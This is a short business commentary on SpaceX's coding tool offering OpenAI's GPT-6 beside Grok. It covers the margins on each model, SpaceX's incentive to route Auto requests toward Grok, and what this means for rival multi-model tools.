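SpaceX gains as the owner of a coding tool but may lose as the maker of Grok. A customer who insists on GPT-6 can now keep their subscription and perhaps use Grok for smaller jobs. But Grok might otherwise have handled the tasks that go to GPT-6, and SpaceX probably earns little on them. If SpaceX pays OpenAI close to list price, it keeps nothing on an individual's GPT requests under the new plans, and only $0.25 per million tokens on a team's. With Grok, it keeps the whole price minus the cost of running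 the model.

SpaceX therefore has a reason to steer customers towards Grok even while it advertises a free choice of models. It could easily do this through the Auto setting. Individuals' Auto requests all count as use of SpaceX's own models, so SpaceX bears the extra cost if Auto picks GPT-6. The customer's bill would be the same either way, and Grok might be adequate for the task.

How much developers use Grok in the tool now depends more on its merits than it did in the autumn, when OpenAI's best models were missing. If they keep using Grok for much of their difficult work with GPT-6 in the same menu, IDC was right that people underestimated it. If its use shrinks to routine edits and tasks Auto routes to it, its earlier adoption probably owed more to price and the lack of a newer GPT.

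Other multi-model tools lose a possible selling point. If OpenAI had left, GitHub Copilot, Cognition and Factory could have pitched themselves to teams that wanted GPT and Claude under one managed account. They can still point to Grok Build's owner as a risk, but that is a much weaker selling point than offering a model Grok Build lacks.
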